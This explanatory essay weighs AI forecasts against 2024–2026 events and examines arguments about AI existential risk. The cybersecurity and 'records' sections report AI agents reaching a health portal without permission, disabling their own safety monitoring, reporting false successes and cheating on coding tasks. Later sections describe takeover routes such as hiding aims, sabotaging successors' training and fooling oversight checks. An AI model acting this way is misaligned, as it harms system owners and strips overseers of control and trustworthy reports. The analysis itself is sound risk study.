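Voters also got wrong information from chatbots that nobody had set up to deceive them. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults had asked a chatbot about the 2026 election, and an audit in which most answers about how, when and where to vote were accurate 92 to 95 percent of the time. Eight percent of adults is about 21 million people. Even at that accuracy, if each had asked one such question, between 1 million and 1.7 million would have received a wrong answer. Most of them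 probably asked about other things, so the real number may be much lower.

### Computer security

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, a forecast for the next two years. The centre expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks, mainly by making attackers better at familiar tasks such as choosing targets and writing convincing fraudulent messages. It thought only attackers with considerable resources would manage more advanced uses, and probably not before 2025.

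Attackers did use AI in these ways, and in 2025 some began to hand it most of the work. Anthropic reported that August that a criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers, and then demanded money not to publish it. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published that November, Anthropic said that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used the same agent against about thirty companies and government agencies and had broken into a few. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each operation. People still had to check the results, because the agent reported some successes that were false, such as obtaining passwords that didn't work.

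If AI does 90 percent of the labour in an attack and people take as long as before to do the rest, the same gang can carry out ten times as many attacks. If each attack is half as likely to succeed, the gang still has five times as many successes, unless defenders respond. The 2024 forecast was right about who would attack and roughly right about the date, but it mostly treated AI as an assistant to human attackers.

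Some intrusions had no human attacker. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*) and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The incident may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

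Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the Medicare breach had minor direct effects but was "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The Hugging Face break-in happened the same summer. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, by the count in Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), though not all were break-ins.

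A risk model that counted only people with hostile intent would have predicted no harm by this route, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to attack Medicare.

Misalignment researchers had long warned about this sort of behaviour, in which AI systems seek access nobody has given them. It is less clear whether the Medicare agent was misaligned in a deeper sense. It may have been trying too hard to finish its research task. OpenAI suggested such over-persistence as a possible explanation for two other cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, but said it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The distinction makes little difference to the immediate damage a computer system's owner suffers. It matters more for prediction, because an agent that oversteps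 only when its task is blocked should be easier to anticipate than one that pursues some other aim.

### Personal life

In October 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion" well before it had superhuman general intelligence. He thought this might lead to some very strange outcomes.

Experiments suggest that chatbots are persuasive. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. *Persuading voters using human-AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters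 about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Effects in Canada and Poland were around 10 points.

The participants in these studies had agreed to discuss politics with a machine. Few people choose to do that, and campaigns can't make them. Persuasion therefore looks like another case in which the capability exists but the expected use has not followed.

Many people now talk to chatbots about their private lives. A *companion chatbot* is one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, whether or not its developer designed it for that. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) surveyed 1,060 American teenagers and found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent did so at least a few times a month. A Pew survey published in early 2026 covered a narrower use and found that 12 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or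 advice. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that a third of about 2,000 people in Britain had used AI for emotional purposes in the previous year, but only 4 percent did so daily.

Confiding in chatbots looks much rarer in records of conversations than in surveys. Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified 1.9 percent of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. In Anthropic's analysis of Claude that year, users sought emotional support or something similar in 2.9 percent of conversations. Both the surveys and the records can be accurate. If one person in three confides in a chatbot a few times a year and asks it for recipes and help with spreadsheets every week, only a small percentage of all messages will be personal. Minitel's users also used an information service for private conversation, but messaging took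 up a far larger share of their time on it.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal, since people in distress may turn to it for help.

Evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness is mixed. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, at least for a short time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation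 but not how long people spent on it, so lonely people may have used it more. The two findings could both be right if a conversation helps for an evening but people who rely on chatbots see less of their friends.

Chatbots can also influence people without anyone planning to persuade them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used an AI classifier to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases in which the chatbot might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. The classifier found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for example when Claude confirmed a user's unfounded suspicions. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others. Forecasters of AI persuasion usually expected someone to use AI to spread a message, but in these conversations users often brought the belief themselves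 and wanted the chatbot to agree.

### Work

In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, Altman also wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". By late 2026, surveys differed widely on how much of this had happened.

| Source | Who answers | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | Businesses | The business uses AI | About 25% |
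| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees | Uses AI at work daily | 16% |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies | AI has had any effect on operating profit | 37%, unchanged |

The Census figure comes from Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), the Gallup figures from *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the last from McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

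The Census and Gallup figures differ mainly because the Census counts businesses and Gallup counts people. Most American businesses are very small. A hypothetical economy might have 90 firms with 5 employees each and 10 firms with 500 each. If 18 of the small firms and 7 of the large ones use AI, then 25 percent of firms use it, but those firms employ 66 percent of the workers. If four-fifths of the workers at those firms use AI at least occasionally, 53 percent of all workers do. Both surveys could therefore describe the same economy accurately.

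An employee may use a chatbot without the owner knowing, which raises Gallup's figure but not the Census Bureau's. The Census Bureau's figure also depends on how the question is worded. It rose at once in late 2025, when the bureau began asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods or services. Use also varies by industry, with more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms using AI.

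McKinsey's figure for companies profiting from AI (37 percent) can be higher than the Census Bureau's figure for companies using it (25 percent) because McKinsey surveys managers around the world, many of them at large companies, where AI is much more common. McKinsey's figure also doesn't show how much companies gained, since one that added 1 percent to its profits counts the same as one that added 20 percent. The share could stay flat while the same companies gained more, or while competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers.

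So Altman's forecast was more accurate about the arrival of agents than about their effects. Companies had given AI a great deal of software development work by late 2026, but most companies in McKinsey's survey still saw no effect on profit. The low rate of daily use also somewhat supports the view that AI spreads slowly through the economy. But it is weak evidence about AI companies' own use, because a national average would barely change if a few of them handed over nearly all their research to AI.

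### What records of ordinary use leave out

People learn about an incident only if somebody notices and reports it. The Medicare breach happened in June, but OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, describes officials' anger at the delay, while Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) found signs of delay within the government as well. Anyone who counted public reports of such breaches in August would have missed this one. Most cases OpenAI had published by mid-October dated from May or June. Its agents may have behaved better afterwards, or the company may not yet have found or published the later cases.

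If victims notice half of all intrusions, and the companies responsible publish half of those, 19 published cases imply 76 real ones. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. The true proportions can also change, so the published count may rise because agents are misbehaving more or because companies are looking harder.

Another weakness of incident databases is that they depend heavily on news coverage. In the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, the entry *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* (2026) includes an AI-written summary with the claim that deepfake ads were "eroding voter trust". The ads did run, but their effect on trust would need separate evidence. An analyst who adds up such entries is counting reported events together with interpretations of them.

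Safeguards also prevent some harms that would otherwise appear in the record. Suppose a company blocks 95 of every 100 attempts to misuse its model, and the other five cause harm. Someone who looked only at the five might conclude that few people want to misuse AI and that the safeguards are unnecessary. If the company removed the safeguards, harm could rise twentyfold. This makes open models especially hard to judge, because records from ChatGPT or Claude may be a poor guide to what people would do with an equally capable model that refused nothing.

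The hardest risk to estimate from everyday use is a catastrophe that would happen only once. Billions of conversations provide good evidence about harms that occur once in every thousand or million, such as the distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues looked for, but much less about an event nobody has yet seen. If a disaster happened at random three times a year on average, about one year in twenty would still pass without one. A single year without a disaster would therefore rule out even that rate with only about 95 percent confidence, however many harmless conversations people had. Longer experience would narrow the range only if the systems stayed the same, but developers now replace their leading models every few months, and each new model may be able to do things that earlier ones couldn't.

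## The argument that the outcome can be known without the route

Forecasters have often misjudged who would use a technology and how other people would respond. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that record and still defend their forecast about AI, because they think the end of a process is sometimes much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that everyone on Earth will die if anyone uses methods like today's to build a *superintelligence*, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task.

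### Hard calls and easy calls

Yudkowsky and Soares divide predictions into hard calls and easy calls. It is hard to predict which numbers a stranger will choose for next week's lottery, but easy to predict that the stranger won't win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube in hot water will be in ten minutes, but we can predict that the ice will have melted. In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes their comment on such cases in physics: "we know where almost all paths lead".

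Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, notes in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when someone will build superintelligence, whether it will take new methods, or how it would kill people. All of these are hard to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome is easy to predict, and they compare it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program. Someone playing against Stockfish can't predict its next move but can be nearly certain of losing.

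Yudkowsky made the same point in 2008, in *Belief in Intelligence*. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can predict that you will arrive without being able to predict a single turn. You need to know that your friend wants you to catch the flight, knows the city and plans well enough to get you there, but you don't need to know where the drive starts.

This is why Yudkowsky and Soares are not much troubled by attacks on the story in the middle of their book, in which an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants. On *Resources for Part II*, a page that accompanies the book, they say the story "isn't a prediction". Like Kokotajlo's story about 2026, it is so detailed that it is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but they think the other versions end just as badly.

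Yudkowsky and Soares defend that belief in *Are you just pessimistic?* with the example of a prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A writer could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but the prediction would still be very unlikely to come true, because the world will not arrive at such a specific result unless something powerful is aiming for it. They think that a future in which humans flourish alongside superintelligence is a similarly small target, and that current methods give developers very little control over what an AI aims for.

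### When the reasoning is valid

The chance of an outcome is the average of its chances on each possible route, weighted by how likely each route is:

P(outcome) = the sum, over all routes, of P(route) × P(outcome given that route)

If the outcome has a 95 to 99 percent chance on every route, its overall chance is also in that range, and it hardly matters which route the world takes. But suppose its chance is 99 percent on one route and 10 percent on the only other. The overall chance is then about 90 percent if the first route is 90 percent likely, and about 19 percent if the first route is 10 percent likely. A forecaster can therefore ignore the route only when the outcome is about equally likely on every route that has a serious chance of happening.

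Ice in hot water meets this condition because heat flows from the water to the ice however the molecules move. The mixture settles into an equilibrium, a state it then stays in. The forecaster still has to know the quantities. Melting a 20-gram ice cube at 0°C takes about 6,700 joules, which 200 grams of water gives up by cooling 8 degrees, so water that starts at 80°C can easily melt the cube. But if someone put 300 grams of ice into the same water in a well-insulated flask, about 100 grams would never melt.

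Chess meets the condition for other reasons. The rules are fixed, so neither player can bring in a new piece or call for help. The players' aims are exactly opposed, so they have nothing to bargain over. Their strength is also known from thousands of earlier games. In the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score on average 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

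A big enough advantage in skill can also make up for a handicap. The Chess Programming Wiki records that in 2014 Stockfish beat the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky by 3½ to ½, although he had help from an older program. Stockfish then won a two-game match against Hikaru Nakamura while playing each game a pawn short. But the game limits what skill can achieve. If Stockfish had only a king, it could not beat a beginner, because a lone king can't give checkmate. At noughts and crosses, a careful ten-year-old can draw with any opponent, however intelligent.

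### Whether advanced AI has such an endpoint

Critics object that nobody has shown that a world with advanced AI tends towards one particular outcome. Biology has an example of how such a tendency can be shown. *Darwin, Fisher, and a theory of the evolution of the sex ratio* sets out the statistician Ronald Fisher's argument for why most species have about as many males as females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females together have 800 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average 40 offspring and females 10. Parents that tend to produce sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and the tendency will spread until males are no longer scarce. If males become too common, the advantage switches to daughters.

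The philosopher Elliott Sober named this kind of reasoning in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). Rice argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* (2013) that many such explanations are sound even though they don't accurately describe the actual causes. So there is nothing suspicious about predicting an outcome without the steps that lead to it. But Fisher could explain what pushes the sex ratio back whenever it drifts, and critics want to know what would similarly push events back toward human extinction.

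Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the AI itself would steer the world towards the outcome they predict. If a superintelligence's first plan failed, it would try another. Adler breaks their case into three claims: the AI will have goals its makers didn't intend, those goals will be best served without thriving humans, and the AI will be able to get its way. If all three are true, the AI will keep correcting the world's course towards its own goals, much as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees although nobody can say when the heating will come on.

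That answer strongly supports the third claim but does little to support the first two. Suppose a hostile AI has ten plans, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 percent. Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, adds a plan that doesn't require superintelligence, in which AIs no cleverer than people come to rival humanity in numbers and resources. But a longer list of plans doesn't make the AI more likely to be hostile. If the chance of hostility is 50 percent, the chance that the AI is hostile and succeeds is 49 percent with ten plans and can't exceed 50 percent even with a thousand. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would decide to.

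The whale example is meant to support the first two claims, since most possible goals have no place for humans. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the same reasoning would imply that cookies a colleague brings to the office are poisoned, because most conceivable motives for sharing cookies aren't generous, yet people don't draw that conclusion. They also argue that training adjusts every part of a neural network directly, so what developers train for should predict what they get. Similarly, someone who grows up where everybody condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

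Counting possibilities is a poor guide when something selects among them. Almost all strings of letters are gibberish, but most emails make sense because people choose what to write. But Yudkowsky and Soares make the good point that training selects for behaviour, and that many different goals could produce the same friendly behaviour while an AI is weak. They point to an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and to a version of Claude that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues say these failings are rare, and human rather than alien.

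Such cases show that developers sometimes fail to produce the AI they intended. They don't show whether these failures would get worse or better as AI becomes more capable, so the goals of a future superintelligence still seem hard to predict.

### Near and distant events

People can usually forecast next week better than next year, but Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares express great confidence about the final outcome and make no testable predictions about what comes before it.

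Defenders often answer that climate scientists can say more about average temperatures in 2100 than about the weather two months from now. Bostrom argues more generally in *The Future of Humanity* that events further in the future are not always harder to predict. It may be unclear where a traveller will be one hour into a journey, but after five hours she will almost certainly have arrived. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute is an even clearer example. Nobody can predict the minute in which it will decay, but its chance of surviving an hour is 1 in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion.

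These examples refute the claim that nearer events are always easier to predict, but they help Yudkowsky and Soares less than they seem to, because the people who make the distant predictions can also make and check nearer ones. A climate model that forecasts 2100 also forecasts averages for the 2040s. Kasparov had beaten many people before anyone was sure he would beat the next one. Physicists know an atom's half-life because they have watched other atoms of the same kind decay, but nobody has watched other civilisations build superintelligence.

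Some of those who expect disaster say their nearer-term predictions came true. They expected AI to become very capable, to act as an agent instead of a passive tool, and to do things its developers never intended. OpenAI's agents did all of this in 2026. These successes count against people who thought AI would never get so far. But someone who expects capable, unruly agents that developers gradually learn to control would have predicted the same events. If the Medicare breach was 70 percent likely under both theories, it is no reason to prefer either.

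If good behaviour by AI systems would not lower a forecaster's estimate of the danger, bad behaviour should not raise it, and this applies to both camps. Suppose a forecaster starts at 80 percent and thinks a good result and a bad one are equally likely. If the bad result would raise the estimate to 90, the good one should lower it to 70. Yudkowsky and Soares call the friendliness of chatbots weak evidence, because developers trained the chatbots to seem friendly. That is reasonable, but they should then treat unfriendly behaviour as weak evidence too, unless they can explain why it is more revealing.

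### The forecasters' own record

Another objection is that the people who are surest of the outcome have been wrong about how developers would build AI. Yudkowsky expected a small team with modest hardware to build it. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* says that reading old white papers, blog posts and mailing lists left its author with a lower opinion of Yudkowsky's track record. Yudkowsky and Soares have kept their conclusion, although a reviewer at Bayesian Investor recalls that they used to argue from a fairly sudden leap in ability and finds that their book tries to adopt a much broader picture.

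If the outcome really is the same on every route, they were right to stay confident in it after getting the route wrong. Someone who wrongly guesses that a friend driving to the airport will turn left has no reason to doubt that the friend will get there. One of their own examples, which Quirk includes among the easy calls collected from the book, came out this way. The 2006 prediction was that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. DeepMind's AlphaFold was doing this by 2020, though it was nowhere near a superintelligence.

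But the sudden leap was also a reason to expect that people would get no useful warning and that no other AI would be strong enough to interfere. Anyone who gives it up has to find new support for those two expectations or lower their estimate. Somebody also has to decide which calls are easy, and forecasters with a record of overconfidence about hard calls may have mistaken some of them for easy ones. The book admits that even easy calls can fail. In 1972 a bomb broke up an airliner over Czechoslovakia at about 10,000 metres, and a flight attendant, Vesna Vulović, survived the fall, though the other 27 people on board died.

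### The knock-out blow and the population bomb

Forecasters have tried this form of argument before. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". This was an easy prediction because it did not depend on which cities the enemy would choose or how its aircraft would reach them. Officials who expected a knock-out blow from the air reasoned in the same way that civilians would panic wherever the bombs fell. The bombers did get through, but the officials had misjudged how people would respond, and the collapse they expected did not come.

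Having many possible routes did not make their forecast more reliable, because every route depended on the same mistaken belief about civilians. A claim that all routes lead to the same outcome is worth checking for an untested step that the routes share.

Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) has a similar fault. Ehrlich expected enormous famines, and it did not matter to the argument which harvest failed first, because there would be too many people for the food. Big Think's *Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come* points out that the famines he predicted never came, as agricultural efficiency tripled while the population doubled. Farmers and plant breeders responded, and he had allowed too little for that. At 90 he still thought that his only mistake had been the dates, according to Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?*

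Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) places fear of AI at the end of a long series of predicted apocalypses, after nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming. The series is some reason for doubt, but it can't settle much about extinction, because however great the danger was, nobody would be alive to list a prediction that came true. Failed predictions of lesser disasters are better evidence, because people would have survived to record any disaster that happened.

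### Whether a superhuman opponent changes this

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that an AI, unlike a bomb, can change its plan when civilians don't react as expected. Stockfish's victory over a club player is predictable whatever the player does, because the program answers each move with a better one. If an AI surpassed humanity by as much, it would have planned for human responses.

Malo Bourgon, who leads the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a superintelligence would "in principle, probably" have a decisive advantage over everyone else. The host compared it to guns against swords. The comparison is good but imperfect, because at Isandlwana in 1879 a Zulu army armed mostly with spears and shields destroyed a British force that had rifles and artillery. Britain sent more troops and won within months. The war's outcome was still easier to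 predict than the battle's, partly because Britain could lose a battle and try again. An AI might not be able to do that if its first attempt led people to shut it down.

A reader of Understanding AI objects that no AI, however intelligent, can predict chaotic systems such as the weather very far ahead. Another reader replies that squirrels and humans both face chaos, yet humans do much better. The reply is right about contests, where being far better than the opponent is enough to win. But chaos could still slow an AI that has to invent new weapons by experiment.

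So the weakness in the bombing forecast may well disappear once such an AI exists, is hostile and can act freely. But much of this follows from the definition. Yudkowsky and Soares describe superintelligence as smarter than humanity collectively, and it is not surprising that such an AI would win. Their description doesn't cover what people, and the other AIs they have built, would do before an AI reaches that position.

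Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, finds this gap in the story of Sable. When Sable finishes training, it can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its makers do no serious safety testing, AI is not meaningfully regulated, and intelligence agencies blame its attacks on human hackers. A real proof, found with the help of AI, came in November 2026, when AI was watched more closely than in the story. Developers were by then testing their models against safety thresholds, and OpenAI was publishing cases of its own agents misbehaving. Still, OpenAI had taken months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, so Yudkowsky and Soares have reason to expect slow and clumsy responses. But they have not shown that the responses would be too slow on every route.

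Chess has only two players, but Kraus points out that a superintelligence might face billions of people and perhaps billions of capable AI agents. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans wouldn't know how to keep those other AIs on their side either. The outcome then depends again on the AIs' goals. The other AIs are no help if developers can't align any AI, but if developers can align most of them fairly well, the contest looks very different from a game against Stockfish.

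The remaining disagreement is about how sharp the break is between AI that people can correct and AI that they can't. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI is like Microsoft, too powerful to simply switch off but unable to conquer the world. An AI that tried to seize power during this period with a one-in-five chance of success would probably fail, and people would learn from the attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy to captive dragons that wait until they are fully grown and then roast their keepers. Adler adds that any scheme for catching a dangerous AI early has to work the first time it matters, although he is torn and feels that extra safeguards ought to help.

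The argument assumes that the dragons would wait until they were strong enough to get away with it. OpenAI's agents did not wait, and people caught them. That is mildly encouraging, but those agents were probably not plotting anything, and we would have no record of an AI that successfully hid its aims.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity is able to stop the development of superintelligence, and they want an international treaty to do it. Quirk draws a parallel with people who once expected nuclear war to destroy everything within decades. In his view, they were right about the danger and wrong about "humanity’s ability to decide not to die". So even on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, whether everyone dies depends on how people respond before anyone builds a superintelligence, while the outcome is still hard to predict.

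## Which premises of AI risk arguments depend on the mechanism

Yudkowsky and Soares think nearly every route leads to the same outcome, so they don't estimate the steps along any one of them. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits one route into six premises and gives each a probability, so readers can see how much of the argument is about what AI can do and how much is about what people will do with it.

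### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is roughly an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. The systems he worried about would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. The table calls such systems "strategic AI".

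| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Kind of claim | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build strategic AI at a price they can afford | 65% | Capability | Progress may be too slow |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Route | Specialised systems may do the same work |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | Route, partly response | Training against visible power-seeking may go a long way |
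| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Uptake and response | Smaller failures would probably come first and warn people |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Response | People may act once the damage is that large |
| That would be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Value judgement | The AI might create a good future anyway |

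Each probability is conditional on the premises above it being true, so the chance that all six are true is their product, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5 percent. When Carlsmith used low and high values instead, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

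The premise about safe and unsafe versions is the hardest to classify. It is partly a technical claim about how well developers can control an AI's aims, but in this argument the AI itself uses the capability, so its aims are also part of the route.

AI agents can now carry out long plans and break into well-defended computer systems, so someone might reasonably treat the first two premises, on capability and incentives, as settled. The probabilities of the other four multiply to 9.9 percent, so settling the first two only about doubles the estimate. The remaining doubt concerns the AI's aims, how people use and respond to it, and how bad the result would be. However, the 40 percent for the difficulty of building safe AI should probably go up if powerful AI arrives after five or ten years. Carlsmith noted that 50 years was a long time for researchers to get better at controlling AI's objectives,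 and in that case they would have had less.

Carlsmith also suspected that visions of the future like his are usually wrong, often in ways that nobody discussing them had thought of. The old forecasts support this more general doubt.

### Changing one premise and adding a route

If governments and companies react firmly to the first serious failures, $1 trillion of damage becomes much less likely. Lowering the probability of that premise from 65 to 20 percent, with the others unchanged, reduces the overall probability from 5.1 to 1.6 percent.

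But Carlsmith called his total a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. A developer might deploy an unsafe system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

A takeover that starts inside an AI company could succeed even if the damage premise is false, because the AI might do no visible harm until it was too late. The table adds this route, with an invented 10 percent chance that it succeeds if the first three premises are true. It treats the two routes as independent once those premises hold.

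| | Damage premise at 65% | Damage premise at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's route only | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| Carlsmith's route and the internal one | 6.6% | 3.4% |

The same encouraging evidence about how people respond cuts the estimated risk by more than two-thirds if there is one route, and by about half if there are two. Evidence about a premise both routes share would matter more. If safe AI turned out to be easier to build, and the probability of that premise fell from 40 to 10 percent, every figure in the table would fall by three-quarters.

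Some critics think the method produces low numbers because people rarely give a premise a probability near 100 percent, even when they should. If six premises each deserve 99 percent and a cautious forecaster gives them 90, the product is 53 percent instead of 94. Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried a version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He conceded that this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

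*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a forum post, argues that Carlsmith should ask whether people will reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they will avoid one. Reaching that state may need several things to go right. If developers must make their own AI safe, someone must restrain careless competitors, and security staff must keep thieves out, and each has an independent 80 percent chance, then the chance of all three is only 51 percent. This is a fair warning about what a list of premises can leave out, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent was too low. That depends on whether one failure is enough for a catastrophe or people would get another chance.

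### Takeover from inside an AI company

An AI could take over from inside a company even if the public never used it. In the usual version of this argument, a developer gives an AI more and more of its research. The AI has aims that nobody intended and hides them. It uses its access to weaken the company's security, influence the training of its successors or copy itself elsewhere. Meanwhile, it speeds up research so much that the staff can no longer check its work.

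Observers already disagreed about how much AI speeds up AI research when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on the subject in July 2025. According to Newman, Khan and colleagues in *When AI Builds AI*, some saw AI's growing role in research as a sign that full automation was coming, perhaps with a rapid rise in capability that people would struggle to understand or control. Others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

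Companies have since begun to plan for automation. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of another AI company, to lead work on *recursive self-improvement*, using AI to build better AI. The start-up Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the same purpose. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has published a joint statement in which people in the industry say that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research", but that it is hard to predict how much this will speed up progress. Hiring and investment are evidence about uptake inside the industry, because they show that companies want to automate their research, but they don't show that automation works.

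Google DeepMind has provided some of the best evidence on whether AI speeds up AI development, though that evidence seems mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal index of capability rose at a steady rate, and that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

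On November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own, and he expects humans to keep overseeing it.

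Both statements can be true. Google released three more Gemini 4 models between the October report and the interview, so Kavukcuoglu may have been describing something new. AI could also be a major cause of progress without making it faster. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. A company can also release models more often without improving them more quickly.

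The October report is better evidence than Kavukcuoglu's interview because it rests on a measurement, while an executive has reasons to make his company sound as if it is pulling ahead. For now there is little sign that AI had sharply accelerated Google's research by October. But Kavukcuoglu knows more than anyone outside Google about what has happened since, so his statement is a good reason to look closely at the next measurement.

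AI could write most of the code without speeding up AI development much. If coding takes up 30 percent of the time between one model and the next, and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole cycle becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the time might go on running experiments, waiting for computers or deciding what to try. Inferring an explosion in research from the share of AI-written code therefore confuses a capability with its effect.

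A speed-up matters mostly because it leaves people less time to respond. Suppose a company checks its AI for hidden aims every three months. If AI compressed four years of progress into one, the company would make four checks during that progress instead of 16. If each check had an independent one-in-five chance of finding the problem, 16 checks would find it 97 percent of the time and four checks 59 percent. But an AI that can fool one check may be able to fool them all, in which case extra time helps much less.

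The internal route doesn't strictly need research to accelerate, because an AI could sabotage its successor's training even if research continued at an ordinary pace. But slower progress gives staff more chances to notice the sabotage and makes it less likely that one company's AI gets far ahead of everyone else's.

### Where unintended aims might come from

Carlsmith's route and the internal one both require an AI with aims its developers did not intend. Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the result and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained this way might learn to do the task well or to do whatever earns a high score.

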